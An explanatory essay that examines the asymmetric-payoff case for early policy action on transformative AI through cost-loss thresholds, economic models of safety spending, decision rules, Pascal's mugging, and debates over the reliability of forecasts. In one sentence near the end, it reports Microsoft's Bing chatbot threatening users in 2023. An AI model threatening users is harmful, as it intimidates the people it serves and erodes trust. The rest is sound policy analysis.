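# The asymmetric-payoff argument for acting early on transformative AI, and its limits

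## The argument and its terms

The asymmetric-payoff argument is a case for acting early on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when such systems will arrive, or whether they will. Supporters of the argument think policymakers should act anyway, because acting on a false alarm would do much less harm than being unprepared. Householders reason similarly when they buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. The argument has become common in AI policy, where policymakers hear confident forecasts that contradict one another.

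Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. Transformative AI may arrive within the period for which policymakers are planning.
2. If they act early and it does not arrive, or arrives much later, the false alarm costs little.
3. If it does arrive and they act late, the cost is very large.
4. Waiting for certainty means acting late.
5. So policymakers should act now, while they are still uncertain.

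In this argument, a false alarm is a warning or early action that turns out to be unnecessary or premature. A government that prepares in the 2020s for transformative AI that arrives in 2050 has had a false alarm, even though the warning was right about the event. Late action begins only after the transformation is evident, when it can prevent less of the harm.

The premise about waiting answers the objection that policymakers should simply collect more evidence first. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay on planning under uncertainty, argues that the uncertainty is very unlikely to lift until events are upon us, and that by then only blunt, hurried responses will remain. It offers the analogy of a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year, but carries on as before because the experts also find a quiet year credible. Sarma, Bhatt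 and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, take a similar view in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They call waiting for consensus "not viable", since the experts may go on disagreeing until the technology itself settles the question.

### The payoffs in numbers

Suppose that acting now causes a loss of 1 unit whatever happens, and that being unprepared for transformative AI causes a loss of 100. Suppose also, for the moment, that acting now prevents the entire loss of 100.

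| | Transformative AI arrives | It does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| **Act now** | 1 | 1 (false alarm) |
| **Wait** | 100 (late action) | 0 |

Waiting saves 1 unit if transformative AI does not arrive, and acting saves 99 if it does, so the better choice depends on the probability that it arrives, *p*. The expected loss from acting is 1, since the loss is the same in either case. The expected loss from waiting is 100 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), or 100*p*. Acting therefore has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is above 1 percent. At a probability of 10 percent, the expected loss from waiting is ten times the expected loss from acting.

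That 1 percent is the action threshold, the lowest probability of transformative AI at which a measure is worth its cost. Under these assumptions, the threshold equals the cost of the measure divided by the loss, and it is higher for measures that prevent only part of the loss.

The arithmetic clarifies two points that the verbal argument leaves vague. First, "possible" is too weak a word for the opening premise, because the policymaker needs a probability above the threshold over a stated period. Second, the threshold depends entirely on the ratio of 1 to 100, and those numbers are invented. With a ratio of 1 to 5, the threshold would be 20 percent, and forecasters would have to assign a much higher probability to support the argument.

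### RAND's two-sided version

Sarma and colleagues state both the argument and its opposite unusually clearly in one short passage on the asymmetry of costs.

The RAND researchers argue for early action by comparing two scenarios. In the first, transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments have not prepared. Developers deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, systems fail in high-stakes settings, regulation is chaotic, and the United States loses ground to rivals with more coherent strategies. In the second, governments prepare in the 2020s but the technology does not arrive until 2050. The apparent downside is early spending on evaluation infrastructure, technical talent and monitoring capacity, but the researchers regard these as assets that strengthen American leadership in AI on any timeline.

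Their first argument against acting early is that the same resources could have gone to present problems or useful applications of AI. They then warn of premature or badly designed regulation. Compliance costs favour rich incumbents over startups, and barriers to open-source development concentrate power in a few leading laboratories. Some rules could cripple defensive uses of existing AI tools, and others could frighten researchers away from whole lines of work. Nobody can count the innovations that were never pursued, so this loss goes unmeasured.

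Two of their objections apply beyond the examples. The first is that people tend to underweight the losses from overpreparation because they are diffuse and slow, whereas harm from underpreparation is vivid and can be traced to whoever failed to prepare. The "1" in the top row of the table may therefore look small mainly because much of it is hard to see. The second objection concerns the "100". Anyone who can point to a terrible enough outcome can defend one more unit of spending on safety, and then another, and the argument provides no stopping point.

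Both cases could be correct, because they are mostly about different measures. The case for acting draws on evaluators, technical staff and monitoring, whose downsides seem small, while the case against draws mostly on rules that bind developers, whose downsides seem large. Sarma and colleagues themselves end by recommending actions that have value across many scenarios. They accept the asymmetry outright for dangerous capabilities, where the measure they have in mind is again evaluation. They argue that governments should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared is substantially worse than building evaluation infrastructure too soon.

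### Why policymakers do not know

Policymakers can find several estimates of *p*. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of prediction. In April and May 2026, it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and it published the results that June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its definition was demanding. The system had to be commercially available and to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and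 the superforecasters' was 2047.

The median date of 2050 is a poor guide to whether to wait. The same experts gave a 25 percent chance that the system arrives by 2039, again assuming that it arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80 percent gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039, though this combines medians from two separate answers. The panel also rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040, on a scale where electricity is a "technology of the century" and agriculture a "technology of the millennium". On average, the experts gave a 35 percent chance that the effect would be at least as large as agriculture's. Both estimates are far above 1 percent, and the second comes from a question closer to the definition of transformative AI than the one about occupations.

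Later evidence from inside one company suggested faster progress. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research. It used March 2024 to October 2025 as the comparison period and relied mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on that index had been growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95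 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling in the pace of AI progress could be a large change. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress in AI comes from more computing power and better algorithms, and AI assistance mainly speeds up work on the algorithms. For overall progress to double, the algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers, and if the two matter about equally, the researchers' labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. The easy ideas also run out sooner, which raises the requirement further. Cotra guesses, with uncertainty,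 that Anthropic's researchers now work as though sped up about tenfold. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) within a year.

The panel and METR do not strictly contradict each other. The panel answered months before METR published, and its question covered every desk occupation in the economy, while METR studied well-defined tasks at a single firm. Still, some evidence suggests that the panel underestimates how fast AI is improving. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert about 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

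Outsiders must take part of the METR finding on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying the information could help other developers. This secrecy matters to the argument about waiting because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at publicly released models could have seen one jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Scores from the unreleased models ruled out that interpretation, so a government waiting for a clear public signal would have been relying on the wrong data.

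Given such disagreement, Forethought advises spreading one's probability widely rather than picking a side between short and long timelines. The essay's own forecast is unusually wide, with a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80 percent interval of 3 to 100 years.

Some of the disagreement about timing arises because people are forecasting different events, and has little to do with how capable AI will be. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside a laboratory, from when people use it widely and from when society measurably changes. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The wording of a question can also change the answer by decades. In a 2023 survey that the RAND researchers discuss, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform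 humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

People disagree about how long the gap will last. American manufacturing took two to four decades to show broad productivity gains from electricity. Those who expect AI to follow the same pattern point to regulatory approval, liability, the slow reorganisation of firms, and the robots and buildings that physical work requires. Those who expect a faster change reply that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and that a sufficiently capable system could help remove the obstacles to its own adoption. Experts also disagree about how quickly capability would grow once AI reaches human level. Fast growth inside laboratories and slow adoption outside them would be awkward for policymakers, who would see few effects until late.

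The right value of *p* therefore depends on the harm in question. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat from the day it exists, so the relevant probability is that such a model will exist. Mass unemployment would also require employers to deploy the systems, so its probability over the same years is presumably lower. These distinctions would hardly matter with a threshold of 1 percent, since the forecasts above are all well over it. They begin to matter as the threshold rises, and the threshold depends on what the policymaker proposes to do.

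### Preparing, regulating and halting

"Acting early" covers at least three kinds of policy, with very different prices.

Preparing means building a government's own ability to anticipate developments and respond to them, by hiring technical staff, testing models, tracking trends in capability and writing contingency plans. None of this restricts what a company may build. It takes public money and officials' attention, but a later government can cut the programme if it proves unnecessary.

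Regulating means placing binding duties on the people who build or use AI, such as safety requirements that a developer must meet before releasing a model. Much of the cost falls on developers and users rather than on the government's budget, and it includes the lost value of products that are never built. Most of RAND's case against early action applies to regulating. Preparing can overlap with regulating, because evaluators need access to models before release, and a government that compels a company to grant that access has started to regulate.

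Halting means stopping the development of the most advanced models, either for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition. Mowshowitz finds METR's results grim but names a halt, whether imposed by governments or chosen by the laboratories, as one way events could still turn out differently. A halt delays the benefits of new models along with their dangers, and a country that halts alone may fall behind those that do not.

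Supporters and critics often misunderstand each other here because the low cost of preparing is tacitly assumed to apply to regulating or halting too. If the loss is still 100 and each measure still prevents all of it, hypothetical costs of 1 for preparing, 10 for regulating and 30 for halting give action thresholds of 1, 10 and 30 percent. The expert panel's forecasts are well above the thresholds for preparing and regulating. The 35 percent that the experts gave to an agriculture-sized change by 2040 also exceeds the threshold for halting, but the rough 20 percent for AGI by 2039 does not.

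## Calculating when early action is worth its cost

The thresholds of 1, 10 and 30 percent assumed that each measure prevents the entire loss, which hardly any real measure would do. To allow for this, let *C* be the cost of a measure, *L* the loss from being unprepared, and *e* the measure's effectiveness, meaning the share of the expected loss that it would prevent. Policymakers who act pay *C* whatever happens and still bear the part of the loss that the measure fails to prevent, so their expected loss is *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Policymakers who wait expect to lose *pL*. Acting is better when *C* is less than *peL*, or in other words when

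*p* > *C* / (*eL*)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. With *L* still at 100, it behaves like this:

| Cost (*C*) | Effectiveness (*e*) | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 40% |

The first row is the original example. The measure in the second row costs five times as much and works half as well, so it is worthwhile only if the probability is at least ten times as high. The expert panel's rough 20 percent for AGI by 2039 would still justify it. Neither that estimate nor the experts' 35 percent for an agriculture-sized change by 2040 would justify the measure in the third row. A measure that costs 20 and prevents a tenth of the loss has a threshold of 200 percent, so it would cost more than it saved even if transformative AI were certain.

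Meteorologists use the version with *e* equal to 1, which they call the cost-loss ratio, to decide when a forecast justifies protective measures. They have an advantage over AI policymakers because storms recur, so a port can learn from experience how much damage its precautions prevent.

Effectiveness also depends on what would happen otherwise. Suppose early action would prevent 50 percent of the loss, but late action would prevent 30 percent. Acting early then adds only 20 percentage points, and the threshold for a measure costing 5 rises from 10 to 25 percent (ignoring the cost of the late measure). Supporters overstate their case when they compare early action with never acting.

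### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) works through a similar problem in dollars. He takes AI development as given and asks how much the United States should spend to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. The probability in his model is therefore the probability of extinction, a much narrower event than the arrival of transformative AI.

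Jones begins by comparing AI risk to Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts put the catastrophic risk from AI at least that high, so comparable spending might be reasonable. Jones treats the comparison cautiously because the pandemic was short and nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount.

The second step uses the roughly $10 million value that American agencies place on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. This is more than annual GDP per person, which is about $85,000, but it is a single payment to protect all of someone's remaining years. Spread over two decades, it comes to around 5 percent of GDP a year.

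Popular versions of the argument tend to stop here. In slides for an August 2025 talk, Jones follows the same calculation with the line "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?"

The model answers with two assumptions. Spending can remove only a fraction φ of the initial risk δ₀, and a year's worth of GDP removes a fraction ξ of that removable part. If the country spends *G* years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

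δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^*G*]

In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, both fractions are one half, and the danger arrives after ten years. Spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, an effectiveness of 25 percent in the terms used above. Spending a second year's GDP lowers it only to 0.625 percent. A representative citizen, who cares nothing for future generations, keeps spending until giving up another dollar of consumption would hurt more than the extra safety is worth.

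In the baseline, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. Halving either the initial risk or the value of a life lowers the optimum to 8.3 percent. Valuing one future generation as large as the present one raises the optimum to 29.5 percent. Optimal spending falls if mitigation is either less or more effective than in the baseline. It drops to 7.2 percent if a year's GDP removes only 20 percent of the removable risk, because the money achieves little, and to 12.5 percent if it removes 80 percent, because less money is enough.

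Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The initial risk varied from 0 to 2 percent, the share of that risk that could be removed from 0 to 100 percent, and ξ from 0 to 99 percent. Two more sets of simulations added some concern for future people or allowed a risk of up to 10 percent.

| | Main version | One future generation counts | Risk of up to 10% |
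|---|---|---|---|
| Average optimal spending, share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Simulations in which the optimum is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Simulations in which it is at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

The best amount to spend averages 8.1 percent of GDP across the main simulations, but it is zero in a third of them and more than 1 percent in nearly all the others. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, explains that spending nothing is best when the risk is negligible or efforts to reduce it would be ineffective.

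If spending a year's GDP would remove 20 percent of the removable risk, optimal spending is still 7.2 percent of GDP. If it would remove only 10 percent, optimal spending is zero. Lowering the assumed initial risk to 0.1 percent also reduces optimal spending to zero. A modest difference in assumed effectiveness, well within the range that Jones considers plausible, can therefore change optimal spending from more than $2 trillion a year to nothing.

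The headline numbers also look too large. By the value-of-life step, removing the whole 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 per person, or about 12 percent of GDP a year for ten years. Yet the baseline optimum is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year to remove only a third of the risk. The March 2025 draft appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year of lost consumption.

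As a rough check, if *C* is a year's GDP per person ($85,000), *e* is 0.25 and *L* is $10 million, the formula gives an action threshold of 3.4 percent, well above the baseline risk of 1 percent. A smaller programme has a lower threshold, because the first dollars remove the most risk, but it still needs a risk of about 2.5 percent. Large spending can still be justified, because the AI researchers in a survey that Jones cites gave median estimates of 5 or 10 percent for existential risk, depending on the question, and both exceed these thresholds. The main simulations cap the risk at 2 percent, which helps to explain their many results of zero spending. When Jones raises the cap to 10 percent, the share of these results falls from about a third to about an eighth.

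Economists can also dispute *L*. Jones values extinction as the sum of individual deaths. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a published comment on the model, tests that assumption against US spending on asteroid defense. Chevalier estimates that the United States spent at most about $3 billion to lower its ten-year risk of a devastating impact by 0.0012 percentage points. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the benchmark that Chevalier takes from Jones. People may care less about extinction than the sum suggests, or they may find tiny probabilities hard to grasp. Chevalier leaves both possibilities open and still agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly. But using the lower value would make every threshold ten times as high.

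### Choosing without probabilities

Some supporters of early action would rather not rely on a probability at all, because forecasts differ so widely. Minimax regret is a decision rule that does not require one. The regret of a choice is the gap between its outcome and the outcome the best available choice would have had in the same circumstances. The policymaker finds the largest regret each option could bring, then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

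For the measure that costs 5 and prevents half of a loss of 100, the regrets are:

| | Transformative AI arrives | It does not arrive | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act now** | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| **Wait** | 45 | 0 | 45 |

If transformative AI arrives, the total loss is 55 with acting and 100 with waiting, so waiting carries a regret of 45. Minimax regret favours acting by a wide margin. It also favours the measure that costs 20, where the regret is 20 for acting and 30 for waiting, even though that measure passes the expected-loss test only if the probability of transformative AI is above 40 percent. With two options and two outcomes, minimax regret favours acting whenever the action threshold is below 50 percent. This is the same choice as minimising expected loss with a probability of 50 percent, and it does not change even if the real probability is one in a thousand.

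*Maximin*, a more pessimistic rule, compares only the worst outcomes. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two agree only in special cases. Suppose a measure costs 49 and would prevent half of a loss of 100. The worst outcome is 99 with the measure and 100 without it, so maximin favours acting. Minimax regret favours waiting, because acting on a false alarm would waste 49, while waiting would add at most 1 to the total loss.

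Neither rule removes the need for judgment. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that the decision maker has to specify the possible states of the world beforehand. That choice can often determine the recommendation. The table above, for example, includes no state in which the measure backfires. If a badly designed measure could add 60 to the loss instead of preventing half of it, acting would carry a possible regret of 65, against 45 for waiting, and the recommendation would change from acting to waiting.

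Climate economists have applied the rule to emissions cuts, where both kinds of error have been studied for decades. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models of the climate and the economy by combining five scenarios for population and growth, two climate models, two accounts of the cost of cutting emissions, and five accounts of the damage from warming. They worked out the best path of emissions cuts for each model, then tried every path in every model (10,000 combinations) and measured how far each fell short of that model's best path.

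When a policy missed the best level of cumulative emissions by about 500 billion tonnes of carbon, the maximum regret from emitting too much was about fifteen times that from emitting too little, and the average regret was about four times as high. The path with the smallest maximum regret reached full decarbonisation in 2050, nearly thirty years before the path that did best when Rennels and colleagues gave all the models equal weight.

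The climate research looks like the best form of the asymmetric-payoff argument because the researchers estimated the costs of both overreacting and underreacting. They could compare the two only because they had a cost curve for cutting emissions as well as an estimate of the damage from warming. Most of the asymmetry came from scenarios in which warming persistently slows economic growth, rather than reducing output year by year.

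Even so, Rennels and colleagues explored the cost of cutting emissions less thoroughly than the other side of the comparison. Their two accounts of that cost come from the same earlier model and differ mainly in when removing carbon from the air becomes feasible. They acknowledge that they were limited by a shortage of usable cost functions. Their set therefore includes few worlds in which cuts prove ruinously expensive, and judging policies by their largest regret is sensitive to such omissions. Their policies also never adjust as people learn more. For AI, researchers have no comparable cost curve for early regulation, so a claim that its payoffs are asymmetric rests on much less evidence.

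### The number most often missing

In the threshold formula, overstating effectiveness tenfold distorts the answer as much as overstating the probability or the loss tenfold, or understating the cost tenfold. But the evidence is much better for some of these inputs than for others. Repeated surveys have estimated the probability, one of them drawing on more than 2,500 AI researchers. There are official figures for the value of a life. A government programme's budget shows its cost, although the costs of regulation are much harder to see. For effectiveness, Jones had to draw numbers almost evenly from the whole range between useless and nearly perfect.

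The calculation is difficult partly because nobody has settled what the money would buy. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, observes that the costs of fighting Covid were well defined, while what an investment in AI safety involves is less clear. Most mitigation proposals would also affect how AI develops, so spending on safety is hard to separate from slowing the technology down. Chevalier adds that one country's precautions may achieve little if other countries take advantage of them. Countries that badly want the economic benefits could respond to American restraint by taking more risk.

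Advocates often leave out effectiveness. The volcano analogy in Forethought's essay includes a 20 percent chance of an eruption but no estimate of how many people an evacuation plan would save. RAND's case for preparing early describes what could go wrong without preparation but doesn't estimate how much of it preparation would prevent. A forum post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), cites Jones's result as a case for spending 1 to 8 percent of GDP a year. A commenter noted that the post's summary gave no figure for "how much AI risk reduction you get per dollar". The commenter also feared that $100 billion a year, badly spent, could leave the world worse off than no spending, in which case effectiveness would be negative and no probability could justify the measure.

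Some advocates give specific numbers. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley propose a set of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They project that the measures would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. They estimate the total risk at about 1.85 percent, so the measures would need to remove only about a twentieth of it to achieve that reduction. On deliberately cautious assumptions, the reduction is worth $646 billion in American lives. The measures would still break even if they reduced the risk by about 0.06 percentage points.

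That is a modest requirement, and critics can dispute it because it is explicit. But Shulman and Thornley say their chapter lacks room for a full defence of the 0.1 points. They instead offer their judgment that the measures would avert a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand worlds like ours. We can also learn little about AI in particular from the figure, because at most $10 billion of the itemised costs of about $320 billion is for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for defences against pandemics.

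Gan's (2026) *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* is more explicit about AI. It models a laboratory that moves computing power from its customers to safety research during an 18-month period of rapid progress, with the largest shift early on. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. The shift lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent in one case and from 25 percent to 14 percent in another, which implies an effectiveness of 32 percent and 44 percent respectively. Gan describes these results as a conditional scenario built from judgments about risk, so the effectiveness figures follow from the model's assumptions and nobody has measured them.

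Policymakers who lack a good estimate of a measure's effectiveness can still calculate how effective it would have to be. A measure is worth its cost when *e* is greater than *C*/(*pL*). Suppose the chance of AGI by 2039 is roughly 20 percent, the loss is 100, and the hypothetical costs are 1 for preparing, 10 for regulating and 30 for halting. Preparing would then have to prevent more than 5 percent of the loss, and regulating more than 50 percent. Halting would have to prevent more than 150 percent, which is impossible, so it could be worth its cost only with a higher probability, a larger loss or a less costly kind of halt.

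## When the probability is unreliable and the loss is very large

Suppose a policymaker collects forecasts of transformative AI by 2040 that range from 2 to 50 percent. A measure with an action threshold of 1 percent is justified under every forecast. A measure with a threshold of 40 percent is justified only under the highest ones, and the policymaker has no good way to tell whether those are right. Unreliable probabilities therefore weaken the case for burdensome measures much more than the case for modest ones.

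Unreliable forecasts can weaken the case for cheap measures too. If the forecasters share a bias that makes all their answers ten times too high, the range is really 0.2 to 5 percent, and the probability may not reach even the 1 percent threshold. Supporters of early action may be tempted to argue that a large enough loss removes the need for a reliable forecast, because the threshold falls as the loss rises. For example, raising the loss from 100 to 10,000 lowers a threshold of 40 percent to 0.4 percent.

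### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, reasoned this way about religion. Pascal thought that nobody could know whether God exists, and argued that people should bet on God anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* reconstructs the best-known version as a table of payoffs:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
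| **Wager for God** | Infinite | Finite |
| **Wager against God** | Finite | Finite |

If *p* is the probability that God exists, the expected value of wagering for God is ∞ × *p* plus a finite amount, which is infinite for any *p* above zero, however small. The expected value of wagering against God is finite, so wagering for God is better. Likewise, if the loss were infinite, the action threshold would fall to zero for any measure with some effect.

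The same problem can arise with finite numbers, which matters because most policymakers would dismiss an infinite loss. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger without a gun who bargains for Pascal's wallet. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magical powers and will use them to keep a promise. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days for it, so Pascal would give up one day for an expected gain of 100. Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

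Pascal does better earlier in the dialogue, when the mugger offers to bring back 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. He answers that such a large repayment is much less likely than a small one. Policymakers can treat escalating claims about AI the same way, because a predicted loss of 10,000 needs more support than a predicted loss of 100.

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) gives the mugger a new argument, based on research into existential risk and humanity's long-term potential. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives a current example of the expected-value arithmetic in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, where he explains the case for a new institute that will apply mathematics to AI safety. If mathematicians can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. By the same calculation,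 lowering the probability by one in a billion would save about eight lives in expectation. At the $10 million per life that American agencies use, that would justify spending $80 million on a change too small for anyone to detect.

Advocates of other causes can also multiply an unreliable probability by a very large loss. Diderot remarked of Pascal's argument that "An Imam could reason just as well this way", and people worried about asteroids, engineered plagues or hostile aliens could likewise use the argument for AI to support their own causes. If a large enough loss justifies any expense, it justifies all of their programmes at once, and no government can pay for them all. RAND's researchers complained about this lack of a stopping point. To rank the programmes, a government still has to estimate the probabilities and what each programme would achieve.

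Supporters reply that the probabilities claimed for AI are far higher than one in 10 quadrillion. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a blogger reports asking people who work in AI safety how likely human extinction is within a decade. They gave answers such as 10, 20 or 50 percent, and sometimes 99. The blogger's own guess is about 1 percent, roughly the share of Americans in prison or jail, and people routinely reason about chances of that size.

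The reply is right about the probability of disaster, but the mugger's argument depends on the probability that paying him will work. Pascal's 1 in 10 quadrillion is the chance that handing over his wallet will bring him the happy days. The equivalent for AI is the chance that a disaster would otherwise occur *and* that the measure would prevent it, or *p* × *e*. In a comment on the Substack version of *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, someone who works in AI safety made a similar point about careers, saying that the risk may be substantial while one person's influence on it is vanishingly small. Governments have more influence. A national programme that removed a hundredth of a 10 percent risk would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a disaster, which is well within the range of ordinary safety policy.

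Another commenter thought that the blogger had misread the critics, and that they mostly object to counting the septillions of people who might live in the far future, because such a future is improbable. A high risk of near-term extinction makes it even less probable. Policymakers can avoid this objection by counting only people alive today, as Jones does in the baseline.

### The opposing wager

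Pascal's table has no column for a God who punishes believers. Adding one could give each choice both an infinite gain and an infinite loss, and ∞ − ∞ is undefined. Tables about AI often have a similar gap because they leave out the possible losses from delay. AI might help people stop a pandemic or cure diseases that kill millions, and a policy that delays it puts those benefits at risk.

When the stakes are finite, the comparison has an answer. Suppose a measure lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by *a*, but raises the chance of an equally bad catastrophe from other causes by *b*, because useful systems arrive later. The measure is worth (*a* − *b*)*L* − *C*. A larger *L* strengthens the case for the measure if *a* is larger than *b*, and weakens it if *b* is larger. Anyone who appeals to the size of the loss therefore has to show first that the measure lowers the total risk.

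The size of *b* depends mainly on how long the delay lasts. Shulman and Thornley's estimate of 1.85 percent per decade for the largest catastrophes includes the risk from AI. Even if AI would have eliminated every other danger immediately, a one-year delay would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the risk. A one-year halt that lowered the risk from AI by a full percentage point would clearly reduce total risk, but a halt lasting several decades might increase it.

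Deaths from ordinary causes strengthen the opposing wager. About 60 million people die each year, so anyone who expects superintelligence to cure nearly every disease within a few years must count tens of millions of deaths against each year of delay. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves about 80 million lives in expectation. On these assumptions, a year of delay loses nearly as many lives as a one-point reduction in risk saves. People who expect cures to arrive slowly, because clinical trials would still take years, would count far fewer deaths against delay.

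The opposing wager has little bearing on preparation, because a government can hire evaluators and write contingency plans without delaying a vaccine. It is mainly an argument against halts and heavy regulation, which were already hard to justify with unreliable forecasts.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) also state that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* the risk of extinction, though they left the argument for a later essay. A reader replied that Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident about the effect of restrictions either if forecasts are as poor as they think. The reader is right about that claim, but their main case, that the probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy, does not depend on it.

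### Whether such probabilities can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic. The first is to count past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI closely enough. The second is to work from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts because they understand how size relates to frequency. Nobody has such a theory for technological progress and government. The third is personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

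In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A measure worth taking only if the chance is at least 1 percent would therefore be justified by the experts' median but not by the superforecasters'.

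Narayanan and Kapoor show that track records are almost no help in judging who forecasts rare events well. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it faithfully, while the other never gives a figure below 1 percent. An observer would need around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and around a trillion under another, to be 95 percent sure of seeing the faithful forecaster score better. This is a problem for the asymmetric-payoff argument because the second forecaster would approve every measure with a probability threshold under 1 percent, even against dangers with a one-in-a-million chance, and nobody would notice the mistake.

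Published probability estimates may be too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. Some scoring rules also set no limit on the penalty for calling an event impossible when it then happens, so it is safer for forecasters to guess high.

The objection is partly about legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a minister who closes a company's research programme needs a better reason than a forecaster's hunch. The public may not realise that it is a hunch. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) mocks making up a number, and quotes an Anthropic safety researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 percent. In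 *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, Valentine (2026) explains why such statements mislead. Most of the probabilities people meet, such as the odds of surviving an operation, come from a known procedure, so people assume that an expert's figure for AI does too.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, answer that demanding proof first biases policy towards inaction. Companies hold much of the evidence and decide what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and others come without warning. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth. Tobacco and fossil-fuel interests delayed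 regulation for years by calling for more research.

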